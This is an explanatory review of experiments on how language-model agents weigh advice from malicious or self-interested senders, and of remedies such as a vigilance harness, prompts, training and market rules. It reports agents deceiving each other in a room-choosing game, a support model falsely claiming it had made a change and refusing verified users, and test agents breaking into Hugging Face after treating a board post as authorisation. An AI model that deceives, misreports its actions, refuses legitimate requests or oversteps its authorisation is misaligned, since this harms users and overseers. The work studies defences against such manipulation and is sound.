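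The six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, responded more to stronger evidence even without instructions on how to update, and the order of the evidence made only a partial difference. Where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less. This suggests that at least the larger models can weigh evidence reasonably well. But the court eventually saw all the evidence, so it never had to consider what the prosecution might have left out.

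Another test of a receiver comes from Bayesian persuasion, where a rational receiver's beliefs after all the messages it might get must average out to its prior. A sender who argues for the same side whatever the truth may move such a receiver sometimes, but not on average. Cheng and You found that strong models consistently moved the stance of their receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards the target. Ratings from 45 people who reviewed transcripts of these exchanges supported the direction and size of the receiver's changes. Yet a receiver can be too trusting even if each change looks reasonable, because a rational receiver would not keep moving in the sender's direction. The experiment can't establish that Llama was too trusting, because the topics were real controversies without a known answer and some arguments may have contained facts that were new to it.

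### What a stated incentive leaves open

Telling an agent that a seller profits from a sale gives it a reason to discount the seller's claims, but doesn't tell it by how much. That depends on how many such sellers would lie, which could be few in one market and all in another, even if the profit is the same. To tell such markets apart, the agent needs past records or some knowledge of what the seller would lose by lying.

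A model may also reason correctly about a sender's incentives in one setting but fail to use them in another. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies persuasion games in which the receiver knows the sender's payoffs and can always ignore him. A receiver that can credibly threaten to do so may get the sender to commit to a more informative reporting rule. The researchers used language models to solve these games, after testing several models on problems with known solutions. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed. DeepSeek-R1 is also the model whose ratings stopped following the adviser's motives when the recommendation went to a user instead of the model.

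## Do AI agents resist a sender whose motives are hidden?

In most of those experiments, the prompt included some information about what the sender stood to gain. An agent reading a stranger's advice usually has to infer the stranger's aims from the advice itself. Agents in this position often follow bad advice, and some reject honest warnings.

### Advice from "another player"

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six language models on three kinds of task. In the web task, the agent follows links between copies of real web pages, some of which carry viruses, to find a safe download of a video game. In the shopping task, it picks the best of four listings for the same item, one of which is a real scam that the site later removed. In the coding task, it chooses which of four proposed changes to a program to accept. Only one repairs a security flaw,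 and the others leave it in place or add a new one.

Another model, GPT-5, played the adviser. It knew the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of reasons for each decision. A helpful adviser argued for the right choice, while a malicious adviser argued against it or for a bad choice. The agent's instructions described the recommendation only as what "another player" thought the agent should do. In one shopping task, the malicious adviser praised a 1969 Chevrolet convertible that cost half as much as its rivals. The helpful adviser urged caution because the price was so far below the market.

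The table shows the average share of tasks that the six models solved. Robinson and colleagues do not report the last column, which is calculated from the other three.

| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Share of malicious advisers at which listening stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% | 8% |
| Shopping (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% | 34% |
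| Coding (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% | 55% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 33% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping task, models with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than the 25 percent success rate expected from picking a listing at random.

Skill at the task gave models little protection against malicious advice. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved every web task on its own but only a quarter of them with a malicious adviser. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success without an adviser and success with a malicious one was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. In an extra test with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, malicious advice lowered the models' scores by 20 points and helpful advice raised them by 18.

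### How many bad advisers make listening a mistake?

With a malicious adviser, the models fell far below the 71 percent they solved alone, which is the no-message payoff here. That doesn't prove they were irrational, because a rational agent can expect to match that payoff only on average across the senders it might meet, not against the worst of them.

A fairer test mixes the two kinds of adviser. If a share m of advisers are malicious, listening costs 40.6m points and gains 19.9(1 − m). These are equal when

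m = 19.9 ÷ (19.9 + 40.6) = 0.33

Both figures are in percentage points of the same success rate, so they can be compared directly. Listening to advisers would therefore raise the average success rate if fewer than about a third of them were malicious. If half were malicious, as in an even mix of the experiment's two conditions, the models would solve 61 percent of tasks, 10 percentage points less than without an adviser.

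An agent that did whatever it was told would solve nearly every task with a helpful adviser and almost none with a malicious one. It would break even when 29 percent of advisers were malicious. The models' own judgement raised that break-even share by only about four percentage points.

The models also differed widely from the average. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3 points from helpful advice and lost 42 from malicious advice, so it would do better to ignore its advisers if more than 7 percent of them were malicious. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, that threshold was 48 percent. The low threshold for the web task is especially uncertain, because the whole gain from helpful advice there amounts to one of the six models solving one more task.

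Success rates also give all failures the same weight, though paying a scammer is worse than missing the best bargain. Suppose a solved task scores 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a failure caused by a malicious adviser −1. If every failure with a malicious adviser scores −1, listening to advisers stops being worthwhile when about 15 percent of them are malicious.

### Too much trust, or judgement left unused?

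A rational agent could have followed much of this advice if it thought well enough of the adviser. Suppose there are four options, and the agent's own favourite is right with probability q. If it is wrong, each of the other three is equally likely to be right. The adviser knows the answer. With probability h he is helpful and names it, and otherwise he names one of the three wrong options at random. If he recommends something other than the agent's favourite, the two explanations have these weights:

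agent is right: q × (1 − h)/3

adviser is right: (1 − q)/3 × h

The adviser's option is more likely to be right than the agent's own choice when h(1 − q) > q(1 − h), which simplifies to h > q. The agent should therefore switch whenever the probability that the adviser is helpful (h) is higher than the probability that its own choice is right (q).

With q at 71 percent, the agent needs to be more than 71 percent confident that the adviser is helpful. That much confidence isn't absurd, since the agent's instructions introduced the adviser and gave no hint of a conflict of interest. On this reading, the models made a reasonable bet and lost because the experimenters had chosen an adviser with a conflict of interest.

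But an agent can also learn about an adviser from the advice itself. Robinson and colleagues reran the tasks and asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. They conclude that the models could judge the advice but naively trusted the adviser instead.

The averages support this conclusion better in the shopping task than in the coding task. In the shopping task, the models rated malicious recommendations −0.48 on average and solved 22 percent of the tasks. Even if they had given the lowest possible rating to the advice in every task they solved, their ratings in the tasks they failed would have averaged about −0.33. So the models must have followed some recommendations that they would have rated as bad. The same calculation for the coding task gives +0.14, so the models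 may have approved of the advice that misled them there. The calculation is rough because the ratings and the choices come from separate runs.

The malicious coding advice was also harder to refute. In one case, the adviser argued that the correct repair was a "paper shield" because unusual characters in a web address might still get past it. The agent could not run the code to check. By contrast, an agent can see a scam listing's low price in the listing itself.

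Asking for a rating may also have caused the scrutiny it measured, since being able to recognise a bad action does not help a model that never checks for one. A short warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative recovered part of the lost success, so the models' assumptions about the adviser probably mattered too.

### Users who push back

An adviser can also press an agent to abandon an answer it has already given. Basta and colleagues tested this by having simulated users dispute seven models' answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The users gave no reasoning and only disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook without reporting what it said.

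The two measures separate a model's ability to tell right users from wrong ones (d′) from its reluctance to yield (c, which is negative if the model yields readily). For the two GPT-6 models, the kind of pressure mostly changed c. When users disagreed without giving reasons, GPT-6 Luna Pro had a d′ of 1.63 and a c of 1.08. When they repeated the same sentence up to five times, its d′ was 1.72 and its c was −0.07. Repetition made the model much more willing to yield to both right and wrong users, but barely changed how well it told them apart.

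Citations did more damage to the weaker models. The next table compares citations with plain disagreement, which here includes messages where the user also claimed to be, for example, a student or a manager. The last column, again calculated by simple arithmetic, gives the share of users who would have to be right for yielding to gain the model more correct answers than it loses.

| Model and type of challenge | Yields when the user is wrong | Yields when the user is right | d′ | c | Share of users who must be right |
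|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, disagreement | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, citation | 14% | 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Ministral 3 14B, disagreement | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 39% |
| Ministral 3 14B, citation | 78% | 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, disagreement | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, citation | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 | 51% |

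Citations made five of the seven models more willing to yield. They also made four of the seven, DeepSeek and the three Ministral models, worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Only the users who were right cited real textbooks, so a rational reader who recognised the titles would have become better at telling who was right. These four models seem to have responded to the presence of a citation, with little regard for whether the book existed.

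Forceful wording had much less effect. Human raters scored how much pressure each message applied, and only Ministral 3 14B yielded more often as the score rose. The GPT-6 models yielded less often to higher-scoring messages. For every model, the first challenge was almost always the most likely to succeed.

A model can yield too rarely. GPT-6 Luna Pro rejected 60 percent of the correct challenges when the user merely disagreed. If half of users were right and both kinds of error were equally bad, its best c would be 0, and with the same d′ it would reach the right answer about 79 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. Its actual reluctance to yield would be ideal if only about 15 percent of challenges were right. That may well be a sensible assumption for a model that is usually correct, but it is too sceptical for the mix of users in the experiment.

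Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a specific argument supported the change. The instruction cut how often GPT-6 Luna yielded to users who claimed authority, from 7 to 1 percent when the user was wrong and from 61 to 32 percent when the user was right. It mainly made the model less likely to change its answers. Only Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain is doubtful because the model had previously yielded to almost everyone.

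### When a rule says what counts as proof

Yielding in an argument did not predict whether a model would break a rule. In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, which company policy allowed only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Users whose identity was not confirmed then pressed the agent by claiming authority, citing sources, repeating themselves or saying that others agreed.

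Five models never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98 percent of confirmed requests. One of them was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up its correct answers in almost every argument. Under the rule, one message counted as proof and the agent was to disregard the rest, so it didn't need to do the hard part of the inference, which is working out how often an impostor would claim to be an expert. The test used one type of request and a plainly stated rule, so these models may do worse when a policy is vague or the proof is harder to recognise.

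The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3 3B usually followed the rule, but it complied with requests from 36 percent of unconfirmed users who claimed authority, compared with at most 5 percent under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the users whose identity the system had confirmed. In a fifth of the conversations with confirmed users, it falsely reported making the change.

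Models therefore differ in whether they take a bare claim of authority as permission to act. Robinson and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran the code, although any agent on the board could have posted it.

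### Trusting the part that can't be checked

A sender can also support a claim by describing research that the agent cannot inspect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested how six models weigh such descriptions. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of one quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains. It then gave its own estimate. The experimenters varied only how one source, usually an in-house analyst, presented his estimate.

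In one version, the analyst stated only that retention was 75 percent. In another, he added that he had used 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts and applied a standard statistical correction. The models could not check these claims, and an analyst who had done none of this work could have made them just as easily. When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, the models named him the most credible source in 7 to 36 percent of cases when he gave only the figure, and in 62 to 98 percent when he also described his method.

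That increase may be partly justified. Careful analysts probably describe their methods more often than careless ones, and nothing in the conversation suggested that this analyst had a reason to lie. The models also gave little extra weight to technical jargon that didn't fit the task. The experiment had no true retention rate, so nobody can calculate how much a rational reader should have changed their estimate.

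The models made a clearer mistake in a further version, where they could have checked the analyst's statistics. The analyst gave a 95 percent confidence interval, the usual range of statistical uncertainty, of 74.97 to 75.03 percent. With 2,400 accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need around eight million accounts. A rational reader should trust an analyst who reports an impossible result less than one who reports no statistics, because the error suggests carelessness or dishonesty.

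The models did the opposite. When no other source agreed with the analyst, adding valid statistics to the description moved their estimates further towards his. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74 percent as much extra movement. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 68 percent of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure when his statistics were valid, and 67 percent when they were impossible.

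When the same six models reviewed the retention claim by itself, five identified the impossible interval at least 97 percent of the time, and the sixth did so 95 percent of the time. In the group conversation, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned it only 12 to 29 percent of the time, and even then they often endorsed the analyst. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious but still decided to give his analysis significant weight. As in the shopping task, the models failed to use a judgement they could make when asked. However, the review prompt also led them to criticise every valid claim, so finding the fault doesn't show that they could tell good claims from bad ones.

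Sometimes the models failed to recognise the fault at all, so they were not simply ignoring what they knew. In the marketing version, the impossible figure was a probability too small for the number of regions in the experiment. No model spotted this fault more than 23 percent of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact faults to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also tended to trust valid ones less. Their averages are somewhat more encouraging, because the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, though only slightly in some. Without the checklist, Opus 4.5 had treated the two almost identically. With it, the model moved 28 percent of the way towards the analyst when his statistics were impossible and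 50 percent when they were valid. The checklist lowered Opus 4.5's trust in general but also improved its ability to tell the two cases apart.

### Doubting an honest warning

Agents can also lose by refusing to believe a stranger who is telling the truth. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four language models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". An agent scores 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other and 0 if it shares with more. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, but the others don't know that anyone is informed. The agents have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to talk and vote, and their votes are final.

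The informed agent gave an honest warning in 79 of the 392 games, and the 237 listeners in those games often doubted it. Claude Opus 5 voiced doubts in 84 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 76 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65 percent. Of the listeners who voiced doubts, 44 percent entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those who voiced none.

Together, these figures imply that about a third of the warned agents entered that room. If the four agents had ignored the warning and spread out, one to a room, one of the three uninformed agents would have ended up there. The warnings therefore seem to have helped their audience little overall.

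Whether the doubters were too sceptical depends on what they could have known. Everyone in this game wants a food room without company, so an agent has a motive to call a good room dangerous. Suppose a listener can either enter the room it has been warned about, alone, or share a food room with one other agent for 1 point. If the warned room is fatal with probability p, entering it is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

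This is more than 1 only if p is below one third. Before any warning, p is one quarter, so even a fairly weak warning should keep the listener out. If a dishonest agent picks a room at random to warn about, the listener should stay out as long as it thinks the warning has at least a one-in-nine chance of being honest. If a dishonest agent knows where the food is and always warns about a food room, that chance must be at least one in three.

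Informed agents behaved deceptively in 73 percent of games but rarely gave false warnings, so that rate does not by itself justify the doubts. Most of them proposed the death room to another agent or kept quiet while someone else headed for it. Casey and colleagues placed only one game in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, but they gave each game a single category, so other games may contain such lies too. Still, an agent that had played many of these games would probably have learned to distrust invitations and believe warnings from informed agents.

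The difference between 44 and 21 percent does not show that doubt caused agents to enter the death room, because an agent that already wanted a particular room had a reason to argue with anyone who called it dangerous. Casey and colleagues checked part of this explanation and found that only 15 of the 237 listeners had been assigned the death room in someone's plan before the first warning arrived, and those 15 voiced fewer doubts than the rest. That check can't detect a preference the agent had not revealed.

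Some warnings may also have been vague or late, which would make listeners both more doubtful and more likely to choose badly. Honest warnings include hints that a room was risky and attempts to steer others away without giving a reason. The three listeners in each game heard the same informed agent, so the 237 cases aren't independent. The measure of doubt also includes asking the informed agent to justify its warning, which is often sensible.

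Some models entered the death room more often when they had voiced doubts, so differences between models do not explain the whole pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 entered 75 percent of the time when it had voiced doubts and 10 percent when it hadn't. The figures for Grok 4.6 were 92 and 39 percent. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, since each model heard different warnings in different games.

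Another version of the game gives stronger evidence about the source of the doubts. Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was fatal, without saying who. Among games in which the informed agent was honest, the share with at least one agent in the fatal room fell from 88 percent to 0.4 percent, or one game in 229. In the original version, a listener could reasonably wonder how another agent could know which room was fatal, so the same warning deserved more belief once the listener had been told that one of them knew.

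The announcement also changed how the senders behaved, so the fall doesn't measure the listeners' trust alone. Most models became far more honest when they were the informed agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra now named the death room in every game. Staying silent also became harder, because the other agents seemed to press more often for the informed agent to identify itself. Some agents responded by lying. The number of games classified under false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing anything.

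## What brings an AI receiver closer to the benchmark?

A remedy that makes an agent doubt malicious advisers usually makes it doubt helpful ones too. Judging it therefore takes two numbers: what it saves when the adviser is malicious (S) and what it costs when the adviser is helpful (C). If a share m of advisers are malicious, the remedy is better than doing nothing when mS is greater than (1 − m)C, which means

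m > C ÷ (C + S)

It should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to ignore all advice.

### Rating the advice without reading the argument

Robinson and colleagues designed a "vigilance harness" for the agents that had followed malicious advice about downloads, shopping and code. The harness is a program around the model that controls what the model reads and how its answers become an action. It calls the model three times for each decision. In the first call, the model reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action. In the second, it rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice, and this rating is the value v. In the third, it chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.

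The harness then updates λ, its probability that the adviser is helpful, which starts at 0.5. Bayes' rule, with (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood for a helpful adviser and (1 − v)/2 for a malicious one, gives

P = λ(1 + v) ÷ [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves only part of the way from λ to P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

Finally, it compares the new λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model solves such tasks alone. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the agent takes the recommended action only when λ is greater than τ. This matches the previous section's rule that an agent should switch when the adviser is more likely to be helpful than the agent's own choice is to be right.

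For a first message, P is (1 + v)/2, and a favourable rating v raises λ to 0.5 + v²/4. The models solved about 70 percent of tasks alone. With τ at 0.7, the agent follows a first recommendation only if v is above about 0.89, whereas a full Bayesian update would require only 0.4. Helpful recommendations had an average rating of 0.54, well below the agent's threshold, so the harness comes close to ignoring advice. Models using the harness solved 67 percent of tasks with a malicious adviser, 74 percent with a helpful one, and 71 percent with none.

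### Which policy suits which advisers?

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a much simpler remedy. They warned the agent in its prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and instructed it to follow the recommendation only if it seemed correct. The table compares both remedies with ignoring all advice. Gains and losses are in percentage points of tasks solved.

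| Remedy | Saved with a malicious adviser | Cost with a helpful adviser | Better than no remedy if the malicious share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | 18.1 | 15.6 | 46% |
| Harness | 36.4 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Ignoring all advice | 40.6 | 19.9 | 33% |

The last column and the following table show the share of tasks that each policy would solve with different mixes of advisers. These figures come from simple arithmetic on the published averages, and Robinson and colleagues do not report them.

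| Malicious advisers | No remedy | Warning prompt | Harness | Ignoring all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 85.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 71.2% |
| 35% | 69.9% | 66.1% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| 100% | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% | 71.2% |

Using no remedy is best until about 32 percent of advisers are malicious, the harness is best from there to 39 percent, and ignoring all advice is best above that. The warning prompt is never best. The harness's lead is always less than half a point.

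Such a small lead is not meaningful with only 24 tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 69 percent of tasks alone but 60 percent with the harness, regardless of the adviser, so chance could probably produce differences of several points. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With a malicious adviser, the warning prompt recovered less than one point for code but 28 points for shopping. In the Sokoban puzzles, which these averages leave out, the warning prompt did better than the harness against malicious advice, because the models were worse at rating bad moves. If following a scammer is worse than an ordinary failure, both the harness and ignoring advice become worthwhile at a lower share of malicious advisers.

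### Lowering the bar for good advice

Robinson and colleagues also ran the harness with fixed values of τ. In the shopping and coding tasks, the agent makes one decision per task, so λ always ends up between 0.25 and 0.75. With τ at 0.2 the agent should therefore always obey, and it did solve every task with a helpful adviser and none with a malicious one. With τ at 0.8 it should never obey, and it solved 67 to 70 percent whichever adviser it had. With τ at 0.5 it follows exactly those recommendations that it rates above zero. Averaged over the two tasks, the results are as follows:

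| Policy | Solved with a malicious adviser | Solved with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 95% |
| Warning prompt | 46% | 82% |
| Harness, τ set to the model's own success rate | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ set to 0.5 | 57% | 97% |
| Ignoring all advice | 67% | 67% |

With τ at 0.5, the harness beats both the warning prompt and no remedy, whichever adviser the agent has. By the same arithmetic as before, it is the best of the five policies as long as fewer than about 70 percent of advisers are malicious. Most of the benefit seems to come from rating the recommendation in a separate call, where the adviser's argument can't influence the rating. Setting τ to the model's own success rate loses much of that benefit, because the cautious update keeps λ too low.

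Robinson and colleagues conclude instead that the harness works best when τ matches the model's ability, and the results on the web task support this. With τ at 0.5, the models solved 33 percent of web tasks with a helpful adviser, compared with 79 percent alone. The models had rated even the right links at 0.05 on average, probably because most of the pages looked dangerous. The case for 0.5 also depends on picking the best of a few settings after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new tasks.

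The final comparison uses λ and τ but not the latest rating, which is a flaw when advice is repeated. Suppose τ is 0.7 and an adviser's recommendations always rate 0.54. The agent starts following him at the fourth message. After five such messages, it would also follow a recommendation that it rated at −0.47, the average for malicious advice. A patient deceiver could exploit this, much as the dishonest car seller admitted one fault to sell the next car. Requiring each recommendation to have a positive rating before the agent follows it would fix the flaw.

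No setting of τ helps when only the sender knows the state. The rating depends on what the agent can see for itself, such as an asking price that is half the usual one. A listing looks the same whether its gearbox is sound or faulty, so the agent would rate an honest seller's recommendation and a dishonest one's about equally. The harness is therefore useful mainly for advice about options that the agent can assess.

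### Instructions about motives and checks

When Wu and colleagues asked language models to consider a YouTube channel's intentions and incentives in recommending a product, the average correlation with the rational model rose from 0.06 to 0.18. Eight of the twelve increases were statistically significant. GPT-4o improved most and Llama 3.3-70B least. Prompts about conversational norms or bias worked less well.

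Neither S nor C can be calculated here, because the experiment did not measure how good the products really were. The prompt also named the two quantities that the rational model uses, so we would expect the correlation to rise somewhat even if the models judged quality no more accurately.

Basta and colleagues also compared their instruction to change an answer only in response to evidence with a plain instruction not to simply agree with the user. The evidence instruction improved discrimination more than the plain one only for Llama 3.3 70B, and only when users cited sources.

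More detailed guidance can improve how a receiver uses its checks. Mahmud and colleagues identified the highest-earning receiver in each MixTalk case, giving priority to cases where the sender had also done well. They calculated how often these receivers checked each attribute the sender mentioned and how much they spent overall. They added these figures to Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt, with a spending limit 25 percent above the best receivers' average.

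| Change for Grok 4.1 Fast | 12-attribute cases | 24-attribute cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (gap to the best receiver) | −5.1% | −23.6% |
| Cost of checks | −3.1% | −18.7% |
| Payoff | +0.8% | +6.5% |

The improvement came mainly from spending less on checks. Applying the percentages to Grok's tournament averages for the larger cases implies that Grok spent about 0.05 less on checks but earned only about 0.03 more. Its estimates may therefore have become slightly less accurate, although Mahmud and colleagues report no loss of judgement.

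Grok also received the senders' original messages, so no sender could respond to the new checking pattern. If senders learned which attributes Grok rarely checks, they would have a reason to lie about those. Choosing some checks at random would make such lies riskier.

### Training the receiver

Training can reward a model directly for telling good persuasion from bad. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used 2,246 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. After answering, a model received up to three messages, which argued for a wrong answer if it had been correct and for the right answer if it had not. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with almost everything, giving up 97 percent of its correct answers to the knowledge questions and correcting 99 percent of its wrong ones.

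They then trained this model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. One version rewarded only resistance to misleading messages. The other, called holistic, also rewarded accepting corrections. Holistic training raised the model's accuracy on safety questions from 4 to 77 percent when it had received misleading messages. Tan and colleagues report that it also made the model more receptive to corrections, which neither training for resistance alone nor a prompt asking for caution did.

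This result is promising because it covers both kinds of error, but it comes from a small model released in 2024. The model could also learn to compare each message with what it already knew, which a purchasing agent can't do with a stranger's gearbox. On safety questions, it may even have learned to prefer the safest-sounding answer. In the messages, the persuader had no stated interest in the outcome, so the training did not teach the model to reason about incentives.

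Senders can also improve. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train a small Llama model to persuade one receiver. The model also became more persuasive to two receivers that were from other model families and were not used in its training. A receiver that does well against a fixed set of messages may therefore do much worse once senders adapt. A stronger test would retrain the sender after each change to the receiver.

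### Asking for evidence and noticing what is missing

A purchasing agent can also require the seller to provide evidence it can check. For example, it can ask for the number of an inspection report and confirm it with the garage, rather than ask whether the car is sound. The MixTalk replay with automatic proof supports this approach, but the sender in that replay switched from inventing claims to omitting information. The agent therefore also needs a way to notice omissions.

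A fixed form can make omissions visible. If it has fields for whether a report exists and what the report found, a seller with a bad report has to reveal it, lie or leave a blank. The agent still has to know how common reports are, because a blank is much worse news when nearly all sellers have a report than when only half do. In the death-room game of Casey and colleagues, listeners learned something similar from an announcement that somebody had the information, and far fewer games ended with an agent in the fatal room. A simple test in MixTalk would be to drop the receiver's instruction to use a default estimate for missing information and instead provide the share of senders who could have proved each attribute.

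### Markets with proof, liability and records

Better evidence does not help a receiver that draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in a market like the one for car repairs. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts could tell which. A basic treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6. Experts posted their prices in advance.

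In one version, customers could verify which treatment they received and paid the posted price for it. They still couldn't tell which one they needed, but the prices revealed the expert's incentives:

| Price of basic and thorough treatment | Expert's profit on each | What a self-interested expert does | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to give the wrong treatment | 5 |
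| 4 and 6 | 2 and 0 | Always gives the basic treatment | 1 |

The average price is 5 in both rows, but a customer should accept the first price list and refuse the second. In theory, competition leads experts to post the first list, and verification raises the market's total income from 12 to 24. The GPT-5.1 customers focused on how low the prices were and overlooked the difference in profit. Over 16 rounds, the market with verification did no better than an unregulated one.

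Liability worked better in single-round markets, where requiring experts to solve the problem brought in all customers, although experts could still overcharge them. The rule limited what experts could do, so customers did not have to work out the experts' motives. The customer-support agents that Basta and colleagues tested had a similar advantage, because their policy stated exactly what counted as proof.

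Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had small and mixed effects, often slightly reducing overcharging and inadequate treatment but increasing unnecessary treatment. This was a demanding test of reputation, because each customer saw only its own history with an expert. Theory also predicts that such private records change nothing if everyone is self-interested and knows which round is the last. Erlei and Meub did not test a record shared by all customers, which would give each customer more evidence and make a dishonest expert lose more future sales. A shared record could also supply the malicious share m, which an agent needs to decide whether to follow advice.

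Telling the experts to care about customers' outcomes nearly eliminated dishonesty in single-round markets, but a purchasing agent's owner does not control what other people's sellers are told.

### Consulting opponents and penalising lies

An agent can also consult parties with opposite interests, such as a garage that wants a repair budget $120 above the true cost and an insurer that wants it $120 below. Suppose both know the true cost, each can name any figure from $0 to $1,000, and the agent commits to budgeting the average of their figures. If each names the budget it wants, their biases cancel out.

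If the insurer and the garage expect the agent to average their figures, they give extreme ones. For a $300 job, the insurer writes $0 and the garage writes $840, so the agent budgets $420. For a $450 job, they write $0 and $1,000, and the agent budgets $500. In general, the agent's error is the smaller of the $120 bias and the error it would make by budgeting $500 without asking anyone. In this example, averaging opposed senders is therefore never worse than ignoring them, even when their biases are large, whereas believing a single garage literally can be.

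The result holds only if the two senders do not collude and the agent sticks to the average. Mahmud and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which language models debate each other as effective at improving factual accuracy, which provides some related support, but those experiments did not test this averaging rule.

A penalty deters false claims only if it is large enough given the chance of being caught. The owner of the used car gains $2,500 by selling to the agent instead of the dealer. If one lie in four comes to light and he keeps the sale, the penalty must exceed $10,000, which is more than the price of the car. If exposure also cancels the sale, $7,500 is enough, or $2,500 if half of lies come to light. Catching more lies can therefore make very large fines unnecessary. The MixTalk replays can't show how much its penalties contribute, because the replay without penalties also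 removed the checks and the cost of making claims.

The agent has to give more weight to a seller's claim that a car is sound once the penalty takes effect. If the penalty deters nine in ten owners of faulty cars from making that claim, it is as credible as if nine in ten sellers were honest, and an agent that keeps ignoring it will miss good cars.
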